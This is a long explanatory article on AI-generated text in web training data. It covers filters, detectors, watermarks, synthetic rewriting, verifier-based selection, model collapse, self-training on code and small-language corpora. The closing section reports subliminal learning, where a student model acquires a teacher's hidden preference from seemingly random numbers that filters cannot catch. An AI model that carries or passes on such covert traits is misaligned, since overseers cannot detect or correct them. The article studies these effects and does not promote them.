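Some of the rewrites may have deserved their higher scores, since Kang and colleagues found that models learn faster when part of their training data consists of clear rewrites. But the ratings behind the classifier seem too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality only weakly predict which text trains a good model.

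A filter that favours AI prose can increase the share of AI text in the corpus. If 24% of pages contain AI text and those pages pass the filter at twice the rate of human pages, they make up 39% of what remains. If they pass at half the rate, their share falls to 14%. No one has published this ratio of pass rates for a commercial filter.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters remove errors from machine-made text and code, much of it deliberately faulty. Reviewers found defects in 69.6% of a sample of the text and 66.5% of a sample of the code. The researchers then ran the material through reproductions of four public pipelines.

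The code pipeline, StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of the machine-made code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Among the reviewed files that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely improved the code. The three text pipelines gave more varied results.

| Share that survives | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made text, often faulty | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
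| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

If nearly all the raw pages that pass the C4 and FineWeb filters are in English, then about 54% of English pages pass C4 and 31% pass FineWeb, and the faulty text passes somewhat less often. The faulty text passes more often than raw pages in all languages combined, but only 28.1% of those are in English. Most of the faulty text that gets removed fails a rule about the form of the text, and that rule removes genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate.

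DCLM's low survival rate doesn't mean that its classifier recognises errors, either. When the researchers applied that classifier directly, 42.6% of the faulty text scored above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Ordinary slop is probably wrong less often than the faulty text, but these filters wouldn't remove it for its errors.

### Detectors and watermarks

A developer could instead run an AI-text detector over the corpus. Open Pangram, for example, catches 72% of AI pages in English and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. If 24% of the corpus were AI text, removing every page flagged at those rates would cut the AI share to about 8.5%. The human pages lost would come disproportionately from particular sites, because the detector's mistakes cluster there.

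Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score batches of documents instead of single pages, so that errors about individual documents partly cancel out. They measure the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much several small language models disagree about the text's predictability. The score is the distance between these measurements and those of known human writing:

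score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. With only one measurement, the score would be the number of standard deviations from the human average.

The published tests are very small. In 36 artificial collections of 20 documents each, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of contamination, compared with 0.97 for vocabulary alone. The contamination was repetitive text that the researchers had written by hand, which is much easier to spot than fluent AI prose.

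In another test, Myakala and colleagues removed the most suspicious pieces of a mixture and checked whether a small model could still learn eight invented facts from the rest. Removing the pieces didn't help, because the contamination hadn't stopped the model from learning the facts. When they removed 75% of the pieces, they lost some of the documents that contained the facts, and in one version the model then recalled six facts instead of eight.

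The method also takes a lot of computing time, roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core per billion tokens. Graphics chips would be much faster, though the team didn't measure by how much.

Watermarks put evidence of origin into text as a model generates it. In one design, the program uses a secret key at every step to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 would come from that half. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations higher, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

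A crawler can use watermarks to filter out AI text only if the company behind the model adds them and provides a way to check for them. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave the watermark out, and thorough rewriting weakens it. A page with no detectable watermark may therefore still be AI text.

### Old archives, chosen sites and records of origin

Crawl dates are more reliable than any detector for ruling out chatbot text. If Common Crawl copied a page in 2019, ChatGPT didn't write it. Archives from before 2022 largely avoid chatbot text, but older machine writing, such as the machine translations in C4, remains a problem.

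The archives contain a limited amount of text, though. Li and colleagues estimate that removing near-copies across the whole dataset would shrink DCLM-Baseline to about 1 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a pretraining total of 23.8 trillion tokens for a model from the company Reflection. A looser filter would keep more text from the archives, but a model trained only on them would have no information about later events.

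Some projects can rely on older text alone. The wordfreq project estimated how often people use words in dozens of languages. In 2024 its maintainer, Robyn Speer, announced that it would no longer be updated, because AI text had made newer web data unreliable as a record of human language. Twitter and Reddit had also restricted access to their data. Linguists can still use word frequencies from 2021, but chatbot users expect a chatbot to know about more recent events.

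Developers can also choose sites instead of pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared quality scores for 3 million documents on about 530,000 hosts (roughly, websites). About half of the variation in scores was between hosts. Scores for three pages from a host gave a useful estimate of the rest, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per host and then fully copied the best hosts collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page fetched as one that copied a little from every host.

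However, Ostendorff measured quality with the same kinds of classifier that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu use, so a site full of fluent AI articles could score well on its first three pages, and the crawler would then copy all of it. Favouring well-linked sites would probably reduce the AI share, since Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on them, but links are a poor guide to these quality scores. When the collection had room for 10% of pages, choosing hosts by their centrality in the web's network gave between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random. Choosing by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .com and .de, in the collection.

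Using licensed text helps developers more with legal problems than with quality. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Its makers still had to remove boilerplate, text in other languages and near-copies before training on it. Developers can learn from a licence who permits them to use a text, but not whether a model wrote it. Old public-domain books avoid this problem because they predate language models.

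Developers can at least keep good records of where and when each text was found. *RefinedGAW* lists the addresses and dates at which crawlers found each unique text, and links to different versions from the same address. A researcher can use these records to separate a paragraph that was already online in 2018 from one that appeared in 2025, but not to tell whether the author of the newer one used a chatbot. That would take an honest statement from the author or a log from the writing software, and web pages rarely come with either.

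### What the filters cost

Filters also remove human writing that developers might want. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for hateful or sexual text. It compared them on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin and that at least one of the filters had flagged. Of these sentences, one filter, a list of sexual words that C4's developers used, flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

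The same list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a classifier from another dataset, Dolma, flagged only 8.1%. The choice of filter can evidently determine whether a group appears in the data at all. A word list doesn't account for context, so it flags both a sex educator's advice and a pornographic advertisement if they contain a listed word.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower. The percentages for each group cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't show how much of a group's writing is lost from a finished corpus.

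Quality classifiers also narrow the data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's threshold strongly favours some subjects, including science. A breeder's page may fail the filter because she writes as she talks, while an AI summary of it passes. The corpus then keeps her main facts but loses her wording, and perhaps her remark about an unusual breed. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that discarding so much text also deprives large models of useful information once developers have enough computing power for the models to learn from it.

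### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check such losses only if developers publish their methods. Penedo and colleagues describe curation strategies as "closely guarded trade secrets", and Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were disclosing fewer details of their training data, even for open-weight models.

Some recent reports give more detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has separate sections on selecting web pages, code and scientific documents, and on removing duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model and names the datasets for each stage of training, including 5.9 trillion tokens of "diverse, natural data" for pretraining. "Natural" here means that the developers collected the text instead of generating it, so the web pages may still contain AI writing.

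OpenAI's and Anthropic's public summaries contain much less information about what the companies remove from their web data. The European disclosure form has no line for AI text in scraped web pages, so a company could complete it correctly without measuring how much of its web data is AI-generated.

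## When does training on AI output help?

Training on AI output helps when making or checking it adds something the new model would otherwise lack, such as facts from a source document or the result of running a program. Developers make large amounts of this kind of synthetic data because good web text is scarce and much of it has the wrong form for a chatbot. Only 2.7% of web data is conversation, according to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI. Developers can instead pay people to write solutions to maths and programming problems, but this is expensive.

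### Rewriting web pages

A developer can make synthetic training data by having a model write about a topic from scratch or rewrite a web page, which is called rephrasing. Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, was written from scratch. Nvidia used rephrasing to make about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus. A rephrased page takes most of its facts from the original, so the model needs less knowledge of its own.

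In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which kinds of rewriting work best. They started with FineWeb pages with high educational scores. Each test model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. In the mixtures, half the tokens were original pages and half were rewrites by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on 12 benchmarks.

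| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
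| DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset tested | 13.77 |

The original pages and the rewrites came from the same collection, so the gain must come from the rewriting. Runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so chance could explain the ranking of some structured formats but not their lead over the original pages.

The results depend heavily on the prompt given to the rewriting model. Nvidia used five prompts for the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, and Niklaus and colleagues tested each one separately. Only the prompt for varied questions and answers beat DCLM. Another, which turns pages into textbook-style passages, scored 11.81, the same as no rewriting.

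A larger rewriting model usually didn't help. With the maths prompt, the average score rose from 13.80 to 15.31 when the Gemma model grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but the 27-billion version scored only 14.76. The pattern was similar when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. One complicated prompt, which has the rewriting model plan before writing, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model. DatologyAI likewise found only small gains from rewriting models above 3 billion parameters. We would expect these results if the facts come mostly from the pages being rewritten.

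DatologyAI tested its rewritten dataset, BeyondWeb, by training models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. In the mixtures that included synthetic text, it made up 40% of the tokens. The model trained with BeyondWeb averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for one trained with the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC and 56.6% for one trained only on ordinary web text. However, the ordinary text came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered dataset, while BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages, so better pages may account for part of the lead. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its curation.

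In the same work, simple summaries of web pages were as useful for training as Cosmopedia, whose text draws mainly on what a much larger model had learned. Training on a model's continuations of existing pages was little better than repeating the pages.

Some of these gains probably come from practice at the format of the tests. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points over DCLM, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Mixing in original pages restored some of the common-sense performance. Models trained only on tutorials averaged 12.32, about two points below those trained on the mixture.

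The best share of synthetic text was 60% to 80%, much higher than the roughly 30% that Kang and colleagues found for Wikipedia-like rewrites. The two teams used different rewrites, and Kang and colleagues judged models by their loss, which doesn't measure how well they answer questions.

Variety in the rewrites seems to matter more than tidiness. The team compared maths problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 texts from each, every Qwen 3 text had both a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models still learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen 3's texts opened with the same word, "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. But variety may not be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text.

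Rewriting can even make use of pages that filters would discard. When the team replaced half of the high-scoring pages with tutorials based on pages that scored 0 or 1, the average rose from 11.82 to 12.99. The computing time is modest, too. The team's dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 hours on graphics chips, while REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took roughly 352,000.

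### How selection changes the data

When a model writes answers or programs without a source document, a verifier can improve the data by rejecting some of them. A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects generated data, such as a test suite, a person or another model. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, express its effect as

q(c|x) = p(c|x) × r(x,c) / Z(x)

Here p(c|x) is the probability that the generator answers problem x with c, and r(x,c) is the probability that the verifier accepts that answer. The result, q(c|x), is the answer's share of the accepted data. Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

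Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are correct. A verifier that accepts 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the incorrect ones keeps 380 correct programs and 120 incorrect ones, so 76% of the accepted programs are correct. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of the incorrect programs, it keeps 540 of them, and only about 41% of the accepted programs are correct, compared with 40% before filtering.

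The same calculation is simpler with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after checking = odds before × (pass rate of right answers / pass rate of wrong answers)

The first verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.75 and the second by 1.06. If right and wrong answers pass equally often, the factor is 1 and checking doesn't reduce the error rate. Low-value AI output is close to this case, because someone who publishes nearly everything a model writes passes on its errors at nearly the original rate.

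A verifier that works well on easy problems can fail on hard ones. If the model gets only 1% of the programs right, only 4.6% of the programs the first verifier accepts are right, because wrong programs so outnumbered right ones to begin with.

Repeating the process helps only if the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose the next model reproduces the accepted data exactly, so 76% of its programs are right. If the verifier has an independent 20% chance of passing any wrong program, a second round raises the share to 94%. But a fixed test suite gives the same program the same result every time, so the 120 wrong programs that passed once will pass again and the share will stay at 76%.

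Selection also can't add an answer that the generator never produces. If p(c|x) is zero, so is q(c|x). A verifier that accepts ordinary answers more often than unusual ones will make the accepted data less varied, even if every answer it accepts is right.

### Where the new information comes from

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, were among the first to study how verification changes the theory of model collapse. They analysed a learner that sorts items into two classes and is trained on synthetic labels with random errors. With enough data, such a learner follows the majority of labels. As checking improves, it therefore switches abruptly from complete failure to perfect accuracy once right labels outnumber wrong ones. It would succeed with 76% of the labels right and fail with 41%. But real models make the same mistakes repeatedly, and following the majority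 doesn't remove a mistake that most of the data share.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, allowed for a verifier with a consistent bias. In their version of linear regression, the verifier has an approximate rule and accepts data points that lie close enough to it. A round of checking can make the model more accurate by removing some of the random error. Over many rounds, however, the model moves to the verifier's rule, including any errors in it.

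For example, suppose the verifier's rule overestimates every rabbit's weight by 30 grams, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and the rule's. A model that starts 80 grams too high is 46 grams too high after five rounds and eventually settles at 30. A model that starts only 10 grams too high also settles at 30, so the checking makes it worse. A stricter verifier only makes the model settle there sooner.

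Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 further rounds, a second network rated the generator's pictures, and the next generator trained on the 10% of pictures of each digit rated most realistic. The best score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real pictures. The pictures became much worse when they were not filtered this way.

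The best judging network had trained on the 60,000 real pictures, which makes this result less surprising. The generator was given only 500 of them, but the judge's choices passed on information about the rest. Judges trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and with the weakest judges the results soon stopped improving or got worse.

The team found something similar with news summaries written by a small language model. They kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, scores fluctuated around the starting point. Here the new information came from the human summaries.

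Other verifiers get their information from calculation. Running a program can show whether it gives the right output, even if nobody knew in advance that it would work. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. People can also test a claim against the world, as the breeder does when she keeps a rabbit in a damp shed. A stronger model can be a source of information too, but it may pass on its own errors.

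Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially when models train on earlier models' output without enough real data. They also proved that, under certain conditions, filtering the output by the model's own confidence can prevent this, even if all the training data are synthetic. This seems to make outside information unnecessary for stability, but it doesn't imply that models will keep improving.

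### One round of self-training on code

Code is a good test of self-training because researchers can measure the results by running programs. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, about 9,000 programming questions without answers. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each question and then checked them itself in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real one, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each check up to five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

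One round of training on the accepted solutions raised the model's scores from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9% on two sets of recent programming problems. Training on unchecked solutions lowered both scores. On maths problems, the full set of checks gave an average gain of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 from only asking whether each solution was correct.

But checking isn't always necessary. In the Apple study *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on its own solutions. They removed empty and one-line answers but didn't check whether the rest worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on one of the test sets that Lee and Liang used, and the other five models also improved.

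How the researchers sampled the solutions may explain this. At some points in a program, only one token is right, such as the value after "if n ==". At others, several are reasonable, because the program could continue with a loop or a recursive call. Apple's sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. Training on the resulting code makes wrong tokens less likely where only one is right and still leaves several options elsewhere. Adjusting the original model's temperature, without any further training, never got its score above 43.5%.

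In effect, the sampling settings act as a verifier based on the model's own probabilities. Discarding low-probability output, which removes rare facts from prose, can also remove mistakes from code. The model's output didn't lose variety in this case. On hard problems, the chance that at least one of five attempts worked rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

Unchecked solutions helped in Apple's experiment but hurt in Lee and Liang's, a difference that is harder to explain. Apple chose sampling settings for each model, while Lee and Liang used the same ordinary settings throughout, and the two teams used different questions. Both ran only one round, so neither result shows that a model can keep improving this way.

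### Five rounds of self-training on code

Song and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds with four models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), StarCoder2 (3 billion), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each round, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, the researchers selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps. The experiment compared five ways of choosing the programs:

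- no review
- a compile check, which accepts any program that Python can compile
- fixed rules, which reject programs that are very short or repetitive
- a perplexity filter, which keeps programs that the model itself finds most predictable
- self-scoring, in which the model rates its programs "good" or "bad" and the top quarter go into training

The first two checks and the rules for length and repetition stay the same from round to round. The last two checks depend on the model, so they change when it does.

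The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that solved the problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python tasks with tests.

| Model and benchmark | Start | No review | Compile check | Fixed rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
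| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model ended well below its starting score under every kind of review. No method was consistently best. Self-scoring gave the highest final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, but on MBPP+ two models did best with no review.

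Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs checks from outside the model. Their theory supports this in one situation, when the model comes to accept everything it is likely to write at the same rate. The acceptance rate r is then a constant and cancels out of the selection formula, so q equals p and the review has no effect, however confident the model is in its judgements.

SantaCoder's perplexity filter accepted 16.7% of programs in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth, while the model's HumanEval+ score fell from 7.9% to 6.1% and its MBPP+ score from 14.3% to 3.2%. The published round-by-round figures show this pattern of rising acceptance and falling correctness only for the perplexity filter. The paper names self-scoring as the clearest case, but self-scoring always kept the top quarter of programs, so its acceptance rate couldn't rise.

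Another result suggests that self-scoring wasn't selecting working code. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs selected by self-scoring passed a basic test of whether they would run, about the same as the 33.4% for unreviewed programs. With the compile check, 89.8% passed.

However, the outside checks were very weak. None of them tested whether a program solved its problem, and a program that returns zero for every input still compiles. The 89.8% is also probably too high. In a related analysis of 500 programs, 89.4% counted as running, but most of these had stopped because a software library was missing, and only 11.4% ran without error. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well self-training would work with a good test suite as the verifier.

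The comparisons between methods are also noisy. To test the effect of errors in the compile check, the researchers reversed some of its pass-or-fail results at random. After five rounds, the model kept only 4% of its original HumanEval score with 5% of the results reversed, but 26% with 20% reversed, slightly more than with none reversed. More errors are unlikely to improve a check, so chance probably has a large effect on these scores, and differences of a few points between methods mean little.

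Much of the damage came in the first round. Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 4.5% after one round with the compile check, then rose to 12.7% by the fifth. A slow loss of rare material wouldn't cause such a sudden drop. The training recipe may have been too harsh, with 3,000 steps on only 5,000 short programs. Training the same way on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the drop comes from the recipe. The newer Qwen3 models in the Apple study improved after a round of training on their own code, so an immediate collapse isn't inevitable.

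The four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment covers only fine-tuning. The main runs included no fresh human code, whereas real repositories contain a lot of it. In one test, Song and colleagues made 5% of each round's data fresh and verified. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh data. The results are too noisy to show that fresh data does harm, but this small amount didn't prevent the decline.

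### What a verifier must know

A verifier has to accept a particular generator's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be able to write a right answer itself. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) covers a related point in linear regression by comparing the verifier's tolerance with the first model's typical error. A check that tolerates errors much larger than the model's own will pass almost everything.

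By this standard, a model can sometimes verify its own work without any new facts, because spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it. Lee and Liang's model had the same knowledge when it wrote solutions as when it verified them, but as a verifier it could spend up to 20 further steps on each one, which was enough to improve the data. But self-review can't correct a false belief that affects both the writing and the checking. Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes.

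The theorem by Fu and colleagues and the failure of the perplexity filter are therefore compatible. Filtering by confidence works as long as confident answers are more often right. Once training has made a model confident in its own errors, the filter starts to favour those errors. Stability is also a weak guarantee. Under the perplexity filter, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score stayed at 7.3% for three rounds in a row, less than half of where it began. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that repeatedly check and revise an answer, where the verifier's scores rise while accuracy stays the same.

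Self-review can bring out abilities that a model already has, probably for a limited number of rounds. Continued improvement needs a verifier whose errors differ from the generator's. Running code against tests provides one only if the tests are independent of the generator. Suppose a coding agent writes a program for a rabbit breeder and misreads a weaning age of eight weeks as eight days. If the agent also writes the tests, they will use eight days too, the program will pass, and the mistake will enter the training data as verified code.

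## What else do models inherit from AI text?

A model that trains on AI text can lose variety and rare facts, repeat outdated information, and pick up preferences from the model that wrote the text. Average scores can miss all of these effects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing evaluations obscure how models handle rare knowledge.

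Most of the evidence on these effects comes from text that researchers generated for their experiments. The evidence on AI text found on the web shows that it fills a growing part of small-language corpora, but not how it affects models trained on them.

### Variety and rare words

AI text tends to be less varied than human writing even before any model trains on it. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), vocabulary grew much more slowly in AI text than in human text as the amount of text increased. The range of meanings was only slightly narrower, with a diversity score of 0.951 for AI text and 0.971 for human text.

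Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much more variety disappears in training. The study used OPT-125m, the small Meta model from the best-known experiment on model collapse. In each of ten generations, Le trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on a mixture of Wikipedia text and the previous model's output. Le then counted the different words in each training set, leaving out the 1,000 most common, and compared the total with the first generation's.

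| Human text in the mixture | Rarer words left | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 89% | 52 |

Perplexity on human text started at 47. When half the training text was human, perplexity rose by only 5 points, a 0.10 increase in the loss, but 11% of the rarer words disappeared.

These counts describe the training text. Le also tested the models themselves on abstracts of research papers from 2023 to 2026, which are too recent for OPT-125m to have seen. Models trained on 30% human text had a loss 0.48 higher on rarer words, and 0.21 higher on common words, than models trained only on human abstracts. This means they gave the correct word about 38% less probability when it was rare and 19% less when it was common.

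Filtering made the loss of variety much worse when it favoured predictable text. In a chain with no human text, Le kept the half of each model's output to which that model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rarer words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The text had 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 under random selection.

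Grammar may narrow too. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026), which used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, reports that repeated self-training amplifies surface features of writing and makes deeper sentence structure poorer.

### Fluent but wrong

A model can also go on writing smoothly after its facts have become unreliable. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model. They fine-tuned it over many generations on 8,000 short passages, of which 25%, 50% or 100% were AI continuations of Wikipedia text. They tested each generation on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

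Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. At first the model's answers stay reliable. Then accuracy falls while the model keeps answering confidently and in the right format. In the last stage its output becomes incoherent and its accuracy is close to that of guessing. When the training data was all AI text, the second stage began within a few generations and the third followed. With 50% AI text the second stage began around the middle of the run, and with 25% only near the end.

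One question asked what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. In the run with 50% AI text, the second-generation model assigned a probability of 0.95 to the right answer, but by the eleventh generation the model assigned 0.98 to a wrong one. This shows that a model can be very confident in a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence of forgetting because the original model also got the question wrong.

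Training on one subject slowed the decline. When the team used passages about religion, accuracy on world religions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when they used general Wikipedia text. Over 14 generations, that adds up to a loss of less than one point rather than about 12. This could help someone building a specialised model but does little for a general chatbot.

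The claim that fluency survives is only partly convincing. Perplexity, a standard measure of fluency, reached 170 in the run on general text, against 35 in the run on religion, so the problem was detectable. The decline in accuracy also depended on the form of the prompt. On US history, with 50% AI text, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. The form of the prompt should matter less if the model had only lost the facts, so some of the decline was probably a loss of the ability to follow the prompt.

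Le tested factual knowledge with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Half of them appeared only about once in each training set. When 30% of the text was fresh and the rest came from the previous model, the later generations gave the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained entirely on fresh text.

Le then let the people move to other cities between generations. When 40% of them moved, accuracy fell to 12%, and the models named a former city for another 8% of people. In a second design, each generation started from the previous model instead of a fresh copy of OPT-125m. These models got 65% of cities right when nobody moved. When 40% moved, they got 28% right and named a former city for 21% of people. Models trained only on fresh text named a former city for at most 3%.

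A recent page may therefore contain old information. If a chatbot's 2026 article repeats a rabbit vaccination schedule that vets dropped in 2023, a crawler will still record the page as new.

### Small languages

The evidence from the real web is clearest for South Slavic languages. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe CLASSLA-web 2.0, a collection of 17 billion words in seven languages that they gathered in 2024. They could compare it with their first version because they had made that one with nearly the same software, from crawls in 2021 and 2022.

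For both versions, the team looked at the websites that contributed the most text and removed those that consisted mainly of machine translation, automatically generated text or badly encoded characters. In the western languages of the group, such as Slovenian and Croatian, this removed 1% of texts from the earlier crawl and 15% from the 2024 one. The researchers think the spread of text-generation tools is the likely cause of the increase.

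Some of the fifteenfold rise may come from more thorough inspection, since the team routinely checked only Slovenian and Croatian sites for the first version but checked all seven languages for the second. The 15% also includes older kinds of machine translation. But the team inspected only the 250 largest sites, so junk on smaller ones would have stayed in. About 82% of the texts in the new version of the corpus weren't in the old one, so a developer who wants a large corpus can't rely mainly on pages from before ChatGPT.

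A small language has less human text to dilute the errors. The Montenegrin part of CLASSLA-web 2.0 has about 290 million words, and its developers believe it is the largest general corpus of the language. If someone published 100 million words of careless machine translation and they were added to this corpus, they would make up about 26% of it. The same amount of English would make up about 0.003% of DCLM-Baseline, an English dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens.

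Strict filtering is also less practical for languages with little text. A filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's would leave fewer than 5 million words of the Montenegrin corpus. Automatic detection of AI text is weaker outside English too.

AI text is probably worse in a small language, because the models that write it were trained on fewer examples of that language. Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem on strong collapse shows that a larger share of AI text and a worse AI source both raise the lowest achievable error. A small language is likely to have both, which is a reason to expect more harm, but CLASSLA-web measures only the corpus, not the performance of a model trained on it. The CLASSLA-web team also removed the bad sites before releasing the collection, which has since been used to train Slovenian language models.

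### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A standing instruction tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves pandas.
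2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these continuations without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers from a copy that received no such instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, students named several of the target animals more often than controls did. The largest effect was for Donald Trump. Students of a teacher instructed to love him named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for controls.

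A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of the teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.50 is chance, so a filter that looks for words or suspicious numbers would let them through. However, the effect was far from universal. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any preference.

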